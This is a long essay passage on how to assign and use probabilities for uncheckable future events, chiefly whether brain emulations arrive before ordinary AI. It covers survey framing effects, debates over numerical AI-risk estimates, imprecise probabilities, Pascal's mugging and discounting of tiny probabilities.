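Wording can affect the probabilities that even experts and superforecasters give, as a survey they took after the tournament shows. Hadshar reports their median answers to two questions. One asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% over its previous best year. The other asked for the chance of the same growth by 2100, without the label. The second answer should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. But superforecasters gave 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100, all experts gave 16% and 10%, and AI experts gave 15% and 5%.

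If the same people answered both questions, some of them gave probabilities that a bookmaker could exploit. Maybe the words "transformative AI" brought a reason for the growth to mind, as the invasion of Poland did for Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters. The survey didn't pay people for accuracy, and they answered without discussing the questions, so they probably did worse than they would have with payment and discussion.

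Answers of exactly zero are another sign of trouble. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and eight superforecasters answered zero on each of four extinction questions, making up at least two thirds of the zeros each time. Some of them may have been rounding down from about one in a million. The Brier score would barely penalize that, but under the logarithmic score it would be the worst mistake a forecaster can make.

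Metaculus forecasters give their estimates of emulation-first as percentages, and so did Eth. If asking for "1 in X" instead lowered a 3% estimate just fivefold, the result would be 0.6%, the break-even probability for the $300,000 study in the earlier example. Metaculus could test this by asking half its forecasters for percentages and half for "1 in X", with the same examples for both.

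## Whether an uncheckable belief should carry a precise number

Hanson estimated numerically how useful his own book would be. Sandberg's review quotes a passage in which he expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. When Hanson quoted the passage himself in a blog post about three years after the book came out, the overall figure was 5%, presumably because he had revised the text. In the same post, he raised the overall figure to 80%.

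The original figures imply a surprisingly high probability for Hanson's assumptions. If the analysis is useful in 30% of the futures where they hold and in none of the others, an overall figure of 10% implies a one-in-three chance that the assumptions are true, and 5% implies one in six. Suppose the chance is only 3%, similar to some forecasts of emulation-first. Futures where the assumptions hold would then contribute only 0.03 × 0.30 = 0.9%, so to reach 10% the book would also have to be useful in about 9% of the futures where they fail. Perhaps Hanson expected that, but he doesn't explain in the passage how he arrived at either number.

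Going from 5% to 80% changes the odds from 1:19 to 4:1. If the claim had stayed the same, Hanson would have needed evidence 76 times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. When a reader asked what had happened in three years to justify the increase, Hanson pointed to his theoretical arguments.

He had set out the main one that January in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* Programmers who need new code often start from scratch. Evolution couldn't, because brains had little room for extra hardware, so it had to keep reorganizing what was already there. Hanson infers that the "code" in brains is better integrated than artificial code and stays adaptable for longer. He expects that once ems can run on fast computers, they will keep the jobs that require a view of the big picture, while artificial code handles the details.

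People can already check one consequence of the argument, that code written by programs should be even less well organized than code written by people and become unusable even sooner. A commenter confirmed that programmers regenerate such code instead of editing it, but he was talking about simple tools that turn a database layout into code. Language models that write whole programs would be a much harder test of the argument.

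None of this makes ems more likely to come *first*, and the claim that Hanson rated at 80% no longer required them to. The book had assumed slow progress in ordinary AI, which *AGI Timelines* (2016), on the blog Bayesian Investor, called one of the book's most important assumptions. The new claim was that within some number of economic doublings after an em costs no more than a typical human worker, ems will earn more than some share of world income for a while, and the book will be a useful guide to that period. Hanson left both numbers open, but he thought the book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10%.

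The new claim could still come true if ordinary AI took most human jobs decades before the first em. Hanson expected ems to take over jobs that computers had recently taken from humans. So someone could give emulation-first a 1% chance and still agree with him about the 80%. The claim also doesn't cover a future in which ems never become cheap, so it is odd to call the 80% unconditional.

Hanson offered to bet on it at even odds. A reader proposed betting that em salaries would always stay below 10% of the economy. Such a bet may take a long time to settle, and the reader asked whether a loser in cryonic suspension would have to pay when revived.

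### The case against the number

Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that people are consistently overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. We would eventually discover such overconfidence in most forecasts, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that for some beliefs we won't, and that governments shouldn't act on numbers attached to those beliefs. They are writing about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, but most of their argument also applies to ems.

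Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can convince a skeptic in only three ways. One is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does with accidents. For human extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as similar cases, but they reply that neither is evidence about whether we could lose control of a superintelligent machine. More data on present-day AI wouldn't necessarily help either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology, not the future technology people are worried about.

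Another way to get a probability is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would end agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for technological progress and politics. For the emulation-first scenario, researchers can estimate the cost of scanning a brain and running the result, but they also need to estimate when ordinary AI will arrive, and they have no such theory for that.

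A forecaster who has neither can point to her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a brilliant election forecaster who announced an alien landing wouldn't persuade anybody, since the two subjects have so little in common. They add that a track record can't show whether someone overestimates rare events. They consider two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never says less than 1%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure of identifying the better forecaster from their scores.

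These numbers are so high because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred is about an event with a true probability below 1%. Luck on the other 99 affects their scores far more than the difference on that one. If both answer the same questions, and all of them are about such events, roughly a thousand are enough under either score. Larger errors take fewer questions to detect. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million expects three events in 300 questions, and if none happens, the evidence favors the lower figure by about 20 to 1.

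So Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that nobody could ever detect this bias. Testing forecasters on a thousand questions about coups, eruptions and bank failures would help a great deal in detecting it. But doing well on those questions wouldn't show that a forecaster is good at predicting ems (emulated human brains), and the test doesn't answer the objection about aliens.

### Where the two sides disagree

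Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues the opposite in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He starts by saying that everybody lets an expert call a Mars landing before 2050 "unlikely", and most people would let her distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". But a space agency might act differently at 5% than at 25%, and if she used only words, the agency would have to guess which she meant. A percentage scale works like a hundred such phrases in an order everyone knows.

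He also denies that giving a precise number means claiming precise knowledge. He gives a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin, to a coin biased in an unknown direction, and to an unidentified process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labeled heads and tails. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much anyone knows about them. Similarly, "no" is the right answer both to whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of studies have examined, and to whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has proposed. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask that separately.

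Alexander's most practical argument concerns Samotsvety, a group of top forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, an oil trader will do better over the years by using such numbers than by using random ones. He thinks a number that useful should be called the chance of the event, and that the remaining objections are metaphysical.

Scott Alexander's weakest claim is that someone with no knowledge at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. *69 contra scott alexander on probability*, a podcast episode that answers his five arguments one by one, calls this view "insane". The answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. "Ems first or not" gives ems 50%, while "ems first, trained AI first, programmed AI first, or none of these" gives them 25%. Alexander's better point is that nobody is ever this ignorant. People know that most technologies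 haven't ended the world. They also know that no one has convincingly emulated even a worm, while ordinary AI improves every year.

Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic activity, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and private individuals, so there is little dispute in principle about private reasoning. But they have a lower opinion of the actual numbers, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Alexander agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

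They disagree more about communication. Narayanan and Kapoor think that experts turn vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which politicians then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. But her example also shows how numbers can help. If she had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have learned that she saw a 15% chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently find numbers useful for explaining what they mean too, since they comment that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit near 0.015%.

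The sharpest disagreement is over policy, which Alexander's essay barely discusses. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government must be able to justify restricting people's freedom, and that a company forbidden to release its model doesn't have to accept "some good forecasters feel it's 3%" as a justification. That would be a good argument against a legislature that banned brain scanning because of a 3% chance of ems, but it hardly applies to Hanson, who wanted to write a book, or to a foundation that spends its own money on drafting em law.

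Even for governments, doubt about the numbers doesn't favor inaction as clearly as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can confidently say what would increase it.

### Does the extra precision carry any information?

Data can help show whether a forecaster's exact figures mean anything. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman, Joshua Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament and rounded them to a few coarse steps, such as the ones US intelligence agencies use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which it would not have done on average if the finer distinctions had been noise. The best forecasters' accuracy fell the most. The result didn't depend on extreme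 probabilities, very short horizons or the choice of scoring rule.

The official scale would be particularly unhelpful for ems. Its lowest step, "almost no chance", runs from 1% to 5%, so it can't distinguish Metaculus' 1% from Eth's 3%. It also doesn't cover 0.6%, the break-even probability of the $300,000 study in the earlier example.

Critics also worry that numbers make decision-makers overconfident. Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) by asking national security professionals about hypothetical operations such as a hostage rescue. Those who read the odds as numbers were less willing to support risky action than those who read them in words, and more interested in gathering information. Officials can therefore probably handle a good forecaster's percentage better than critics fear. But when people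 had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made overconfidence worse, particularly among the least accurate, so a person who makes up a percentage may come to believe it too readily.

This evidence may not carry over to ems. Many of the tournament's questions had recognizable precedents, such as earlier elections or ceasefires, and a forecaster who has seen hundreds of her 20% and 25% forecasts resolve can learn to tell those probabilities apart. Nobody has had that practice with forecasts about technologies half a century away.

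Rounding 23% to 20% changes an estimate by about an eighth, but the forecasts of emulation-first differ by a factor of six, and changing the format of a question can shift small probabilities by far more than that. For ems, the digit after the decimal point is almost certainly noise. Knowing whether the probability is closer to 0.1%, 1% or 10% would be useful enough, and the evidence on rounding doesn't show whether anybody knows even that.

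It is still better to keep the number and say what it rests on than to replace it with a word. If 3% is a guess, then "very unlikely" is the same guess with less detail. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser, in which confidence in an estimate depends partly on how sound its evidence is and how widely reasonable people differ about it. For emulation-first, the evidence is weak and reasonable people differ widely, and an author can say so in a sentence after the 3%.

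### Ranges instead of single numbers

She could also stop giving a single number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available on AI catastrophes, but argues that policymakers can ask for things other than probabilities and promotes other tools for handling uncertainty. One long-established alternative is imprecise probability, which represents a belief as a range or set of probabilities.

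The statistician Peter Walley gave the idea a betting interpretation in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The lower end of the range is the most you would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and the upper end is the least you would accept to sell one. Someone whose range for emulation-first is 0.1% to 10% buys at a tenth of a cent or less and sells at 10 cents or more. She needn't trade at prices in between. Walley drops de Finetti's requirement of a single price but still rules out Dutch books.

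James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends such ranges as a better fit to the evidence. In Alexander's example, Joyce would give the fair coin exactly 50%, because the evidence supports only that number. The evidence about the mystery process doesn't single out any number, so he thinks a precise belief goes beyond it. On his account, the belief is a set of probability functions, and you are confident of something only if it holds under every function in the set. If ordinary AI is more likely than ems under all of them, you believe it is more likely, even though you have no exact probability for either.

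Many people's choices fit this picture. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that people often prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, whichever side of the unknown bet they get. If they are trying to win as often as possible, no single probability can explain this preference. For example, someone who thinks a coin with unknown odds has less than a 50% chance of landing heads should be eager to bet on tails.

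But a single probability can also reflect how little someone knows, through how much new evidence would change it. Suppose two people each give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. One is certain that the coin is fair, and the other considers every possible bias equally likely. After ten heads in a row, the first still gives the next toss a 50% chance of heads, while the second gives it 11/12, or about 92%. For ems, an author could therefore report, "3%, but I'd go to 15% if someone emulated a mouse." That gives a reader more information than 3% alone, and arguably more than a range.

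### When the break-even lies inside the range

A range of 0.1% to 10% for emulation-first contains the break-even probability of 0.6%, so the range alone doesn't settle whether to pay for the $300,000 study. With the invented figures from before, the study would gain $50 million if ems came first, on average. At 0.1% it therefore loses $250,000 after costs, and at 10% it gains $4.7 million. To decide, one needs a further rule, and decision theorists have proposed several:

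| Rule | How it applies here | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the option with the best worst case | The study could lose $250,000 on average; doing nothing loses nothing | Don't study |
| Minimize the largest possible regret | At most $250,000 for studying, $4.7 million for not studying | Study |
| Weigh the best case against the worst | Depends on the weights | Study if the best case gets more than about 5% of the weight |
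| Choose anything that is best for some probability in the range | Studying is best above 0.6%, not studying below it | Either |

The first rule resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same commenter asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A study that costs less than $50,000 would meet both conditions, because it gains on average at every estimate in the range. For someone who can't decide about the $300,000 study, a long article by an economist might be the obvious alternative.

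The 5% in the third row means that somebody who is 95% sure that 0.1% is right, and gives only a 5% chance to 10%, is already at break-even. When the possible gain is large and the cost is small, the result depends almost entirely on the top of the range. So it matters a great deal who chose the 10% and why, because people tend to make up figures like "it could be as high as 10%."

Narayanan and Kapoor notice a related effect in scoring. If a forecaster's belief is spread over a range of probabilities, a proper scoring rule rewards her for reporting the mean, though the median might better match what we'd call her belief. Suppose she thinks the probability is as likely to be between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%, and spreads her belief evenly within each range on a logarithmic scale. Her median is 1%, but her mean is about 2.1%. The mean is the correct number for a decision about the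 study, because the expected gain is proportional to the probability. At 2.1%, the study gains about $775,000 on average.

With that spread, she could also calculate how much it would be worth to learn the right probability before deciding. There is about a 39% chance that it is below 0.6%, in which case she'd save the cost of a losing study. The average saving is about $62,000. A cheap investigation into brain scanning might therefore be worth paying for before committing to the book, but a second study as expensive as the first would not. Someone who insists that her range has no spread inside it can't do this calculation, and it isn't clear what she should do instead.

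### Elga's argument for sharp numbers

*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), by the philosopher Adam Elga, identifies a problem with the permissive rule in the last row. The paper opens with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Elga argues that you need a precise probability that the next object is toothpaste, even though this looks like a perfect case for refusing to give one.

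His argument uses two bets, offered one right after the other, to someone who knows that both are coming. Adapted to ems, they might be:

| | Ems first | Ems not first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | +$100 | −$1 |
| Bet B | −$99 | +$2 |
| Both | +$1 | +$1 |

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain a dollar, so it would be foolish to turn both down. A person with a single probability will always want at least one of them, because bet A is favorable above about 1% and bet B below about 2%. But for someone whose probability is a range from 0.1% to 10%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other. The permissive rule allows her to decline A and, a moment later, B, even though declining both gives up a certain dollar.

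One natural reply is that she should judge the two bets together. Elga objects that this makes her choice depend on the past in a strange way. Suppose she has already turned down bet A, and a friend with exactly the same beliefs was never offered it. Both are now offered only bet B. Their prospects are identical, so it seems wrong that she must accept while her friend may refuse.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply in *Should Subjective Probabilities be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga assumes too much about rational choice, and that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Their claim holds here for someone who follows the worst-case rule and looks ahead. Once she holds bet A, adding B turns a possible loss into a sure dollar, so she'll accept B. She knows this in advance, so she accepts A too. She can miss the dollar only if she follows the permissive rule instead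 or refuses to look ahead.

Still, the worst-case rule is hard to accept because it uses only the least favorable probability. It would reject the $300,000 study with a range of 0.1% to 10%, and would still reject it if the top of the range rose to 90%.

Elga's argument is persuasive about action, since people have to accept or reject each offer, and a single number is the simplest way to do this consistently. It's less persuasive about reporting. A forecaster can use 2% when she has to decide something and tell everyone else that she'd have been almost as happy with 1% or 4%. She loses nothing by saying so, and it keeps readers from thinking her estimate is more precise than it is.

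### What happens when experts withhold the number

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. The scenarios ranged from rapid growth powered by fossil fuels to a shift to clean technology.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that officials can't decide how much to spend on avoiding dangerous warming without some idea of how likely it is. He argued that if the experts who wrote the scenarios don't give probabilities, officials will guess them with less knowledge. He showed that the apparent chance of crossing a given temperature depended heavily on which scenarios and climate models one combined. Treating every scenario as equally likely also assigns probabilities, which then depend on how many scenarios of each type there are.

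Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on the scenarios, answered in the same journal that summer. They thought probabilities made sense in the natural sciences, where people can repeat measurements, but not for the social and economic choices behind emissions. Those choices depend on one another, and people can change them in response to the forecast. They feared that Schneider's approach would cover up real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar complaint two decades later.

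Their point about choices is a good one, but experts can address it by giving a conditional probability instead of none at all. An expert can estimate how likely high emissions are *if governments adopt no new climate policies*, and leave it to governments to decide whether to adopt any.

The next set of scenarios suggests that Schneider was right about the guessing. Around 2011, researchers published four pathways for greenhouse gases, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, was near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy. Because it was the most extreme of the four, it produced the clearest signals in climate models, and many studies used it. In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that scientists, journalists and policymakers had come to treat this unlikely, high-risk future as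 the expected one. RCP8.5 would require coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues disputed the criticism in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), arguing that the pathway matched total emissions since 2005 very closely and remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Researchers studying how ice sheets or crops respond to extreme warming also have good reason to use it, whatever its probability. The dispute is about the label "business as usual", which implied that the pathway was a forecast.

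Would published probabilities have prevented this? Perhaps only partly, since modelers would still have wanted a strong signal and newspapers would still have wanted a dramatic number. The probabilities would also have been rough, and in 2011, with Chinese coal use growing fast, experts might have set the one for RCP8.5 too high. But they could have lowered it as coal use leveled off and solar power got cheaper, and a study that said "under a pathway with a 5% chance" would have been much harder to mistake for a prediction. (The 5% is only an example.)

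## Very small probabilities and arguments that may be wrong

A 5% chance is clearly big enough to plan for, and a 1% chance can be too. But the value formula, p × q × G − c, has no lower limit on p. If the stakes are high enough, even studying something with a one-in-a-trillion chance has a positive value under the formula. Philosophers have a thought experiment about a man who exploits this.

### Pascal's mugging

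*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal reasonably answers that he finds the bigger promise harder to believe.

The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal gives a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him, and he values every further day equally. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so Pascal's expected profit in happy days is

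(1 / 10 quadrillion) × 1,000 quadrillion − 1 = 99.

Pascal can't find a mistake in this and hands over his wallet.

The mugger needs no evidence, because whatever nonzero probability p Pascal names, he can promise more than 1/p days. A rival with a wilder story could outbid him, so under this calculation, whoever names the largest number wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in 2007, and Bostrom both used finite numbers, so we can't dismiss the problem by saying that infinities are confusing.

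*Counting on numbers* (Baumann 2009) defends Pascal's first answer, that belief should fall as the promised reward grows. If Pascal's credence in a promise of N days is never more than 1/(2N), his expected gain is at most half a day, so he keeps the wallet. Robin Hanson suggested a reason for such a rule in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the probability that you are one of them should fall roughly in proportion to N. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this "leverage penalty" could also rule out hypotheses probable enough to act on.

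### Why a few percent is different

Hanson's case for studying ems doesn't need an enormous promise. For the $300,000 study to break even, the average gain if ems do come first (q × G) has to be $300,000 divided by p:

| Probability of the premise | Average gain needed if the premise is true |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | $3 million |
| 1% | $30 million |
| 0.1% | $300 million |
| 1 in a million | $300 billion |
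| 1 in 10 quadrillion | $3 sextillion (3 followed by 21 zeros) |

The world economy produces around $100 trillion a year, so the last figure is about 30 million years of output. The $30 million in the second row is less than many governments lose on a bad computer system. A good way to check such an argument is to replace its largest number with an ordinary one, such as $1 billion, and see whether the conclusion still holds. The case for studying ems can still hold after this change if their probability is 1%, but the mugger's argument fails.

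*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise argues that Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to disasters caused by AI when their claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such causes to voting, where the chance that one vote decides the result is small but few people feel mugged.

One argument involving brain emulation does resemble the mugging. Harris's *Summary*, which covers a philosophy paper on tiny probabilities, describes a charity that wants to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue almost forever. Its staff admit that the project is probably physically impossible, and only the immense payoff, G, makes it look worthwhile. Hanson's argument relies instead on a modest p.

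An argument can depend on a very small probability even when p is modest, because q can be tiny. Someone could say that ems have a 3% chance of coming first, that trillions of ems might then live, and that a tweet about them is therefore worth writing even if it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of improving their lives. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* uses this kind of argument to get a free pint of beer. He claims no magic and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action affects it.

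So the number that matters is p × q, the chance that the study makes a difference. If p is 3% and q is 5%, it is about 1 in 670. If both are 0.5%, it is 1 in 40,000, which is small but still 250 billion times as large as the chance Pascal gave the mugger.

### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

Very low probabilities usually come from an argument, and the argument may be wrong. Suppose somebody argues that ordinary AI will arrive within ten years, that nobody could possibly scan and run a human brain by then, and that emulation-first therefore has only a 0.1% chance. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is really a conditional probability, since it assumes that the argument is sound. With X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

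P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If you trust the argument at 90%, and would say 5% if it turned out to be unsound, then

P(ems first) = 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0059, or about 0.6%.

This total is six times the argument's own figure and almost exactly the break-even probability of the $300,000 study. About 85% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If you were 99% confident in the argument, the total would still be 0.15%.

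The 5% is easy to get wrong because it should be your probability *given that this argument fails*, which may not be what you believed before you heard it. The argument fails if human-level AI takes 15 years instead of ten, but that hardly makes ems more likely, whereas a delay of a century would make them much more likely. Someone who thinks small failures are much more likely than large ones might use 1% instead of 5%, which lowers the total to 0.19%.

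Ord and colleagues were mainly worried about safety reports on physics experiments. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there's a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They don't think a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is pessimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the same scrutiny as papers in top journals. They also cite hospital studies suggesting that staff get the dose wrong 1 to 2% of the time.

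They also describe a flaw in a real safety case. Physicists had argued that a collider at Brookhaven was safe partly because natural collisions in space hadn't destroyed the Earth or the Moon. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to observe its destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still below one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion was apparently right despite the flaw.

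No argument about a new experiment is reliable enough to support the most extreme probability estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference in Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^−40. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is so much larger that replacing 10^−40 with 10^−20 would make no practical difference.

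To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's background theory, its model and its calculations separately. For the argument against ems, the theory might be that training ever larger systems leads to human-level AI, and the model might be a forecast of when that will happen. If you are 95% confident in the theory, 95% confident in the model given the theory, and 99.7% confident in the calculations, your confidence in the whole argument is about 90%.

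A second argument helps if it can fail independently of the first. If two independent arguments each imply a probability of 0.1% and you are 90% confident in each, there's only a 1% chance that both fail, and the overall probability of the scenario drops from 0.59% to 0.15%. Most arguments against emulation-first aren't independent, because they share the assumption that ordinary AI will arrive soon. Eth's doubts about the side channels between neurons are closer to an independent argument, since they apply however long AI takes.

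The same step lowers the probability when the argument is *for* ems. In 1994 Hanson called the scenario "rather likely", which we could read as 70%. Someone who trusts his argument at 10%, and would otherwise say 1%, should say

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.079, or about 8%.

If a forecaster gives Hanson's argument only a 3% chance of being right, she gets about a 3% chance that emulations (ems) will come first. So someone who gives that scenario a 3% chance may think the argument is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but that ems will probably come first if it isn't, rather than finding the argument slightly persuasive.

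Bostrom's mugger uses human fallibility too, reminding Pascal that we all make mistakes, which makes it hard to justify an extremely small probability. Ord and colleagues consider whether their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that, with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. That answer is less convincing for the mugger than for the pencil, because he has said which action leads to the reward. If his story makes that action even slightly more likely than the alternative to bring the reward, a large enough promise will make up for the small difference in probability.

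### Shrinking a rough estimate

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, had a different answer to the mugger. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he argued that people should adjust every rough estimate toward what they would have expected without it, and that they usually adjust far too little.

His everyday example is a beer-ranking site that effectively gives each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66 stars. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores (5 + 10 × 3.66)/11, or about 3.8, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9.

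For charities there are no reviews to count, so Karnofsky used bell curves (normal distributions). Suppose that before seeing an estimate, you expect an action's value to be around m, with a standard deviation of s. (This is your prior.) Somebody then estimates the value at x, with a standard error of e. Your new best guess is the average of m and x, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

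new mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

If the prior has mean 0 and spread 1, and the estimate is 100 with an error of 10, this gives

(0 + 100/100) / (1 + 1/100) = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99.

An estimate of 100 has shrunk to about 1. It would have shrunk to 50 if the error were 1, and to 0.01 if the error were 100.

In the mugger's case, Karnofsky assumes that the error is as large as the claim. The formula then becomes X/(X² + 1), which is just under 1/X for a large claim, so doubling the promise roughly halves its value.

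The $300,000 study doesn't come out well either. At a p of 3%, its estimated gain before cost was $1.5 million. Suppose similar studies are on average worth exactly what they cost, with a spread of $300,000, and that the estimate could easily be off by its full $1.5 million. The estimate then gets a weight of only 1/26, and the expected profit falls from $1.2 million to about $46,000. (The spread and the error are invented, like the rest of the example.)

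Choosing among many projects is a further reason to shrink estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that even if each estimate is unbiased, the project with the highest one will usually disappoint, because a lucky error helped it rank first. If a funder compares a hundred equally good studies, the best-looking one will appear about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. Hanson's call for a hundred books on a hundred scenarios would avoid this curse if all hundred were written, but a funder who could afford only one would face it.

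The formula assumes that the prior and the errors follow bell curves, that their spreads are known, and that the errors are independent of the true values. The bell-shaped prior is the hardest to defend. With a spread of 1, it gives a value of 100 or more a probability of less than 1 in 10^2,000, so it practically rules out any claim of such a value in advance.

Toby Ord objected in the comments that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is right for cases like the mugging. The choice of prior greatly affects the result. Under a Cauchy distribution, which has much fatter tails, with half its probability between −1 and 1, the estimate of 100 with an error of 10 shrinks only to about 98.

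Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the prior's spread. He took an estimate that a charity could save a life for $100 and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. A typical charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. Nobody had the data to say which spread was right. Karnofsky admitted that it isn't even clear which charities to average over. The problem is worse for ems, because we could compare Hanson's book with other futurist books, with other economics books, or with the few early studies of technologies that later arrived.

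Karnofsky and Ord also disagreed about *Probing the Improbable*, a paper Ord coauthored. It supposes a 90% chance that its own argument is wrong, and finds that the remaining 10% would still raise a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in ten million. Karnofsky thought this was the kind of fixed discount that lets the mugger win, because if you give every claim, however extravagant, a 10% or even a 0.01% chance of being right, a larger claim always gets a larger expected value. Ord replied that his method is consistent with Bayesian probability and only uses a different prior.

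I think both are right about their own cases. A fixed discount is reasonable for a safety report, since P(X) can't exceed 100%, but not for a promise with no upper limit. For ems, p can't exceed 100% either, so a fixed discount is fine there too. Karnofsky's adjustment should apply to G, which people can make as large as they like.

Even a good adjustment for mistakes in one's own estimates probably won't stop every mugger. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), which continues Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to make such an adjustment, and it protects him from some muggings but not all.

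### Ignoring tiny probabilities, or accepting them

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that people should round small probabilities down to zero before they calculate expected value. He named this Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested much the same thing in 1714, according to Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*. One of Monton's reasons is that we only live once. Someone who could take the same long shot billions of times would eventually average about its expected value per bet, but nobody lives long enough to do that.

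The problem is where to set the threshold below which probabilities can be ignored. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists three proposals. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he considers the choice partly subjective. Monton's rule lets Bostrom's Pascal ignore the mugger's promise, because Pascal gives it a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being kept. If he had thought it ten times more likely, the rule would not have spared him from paying.

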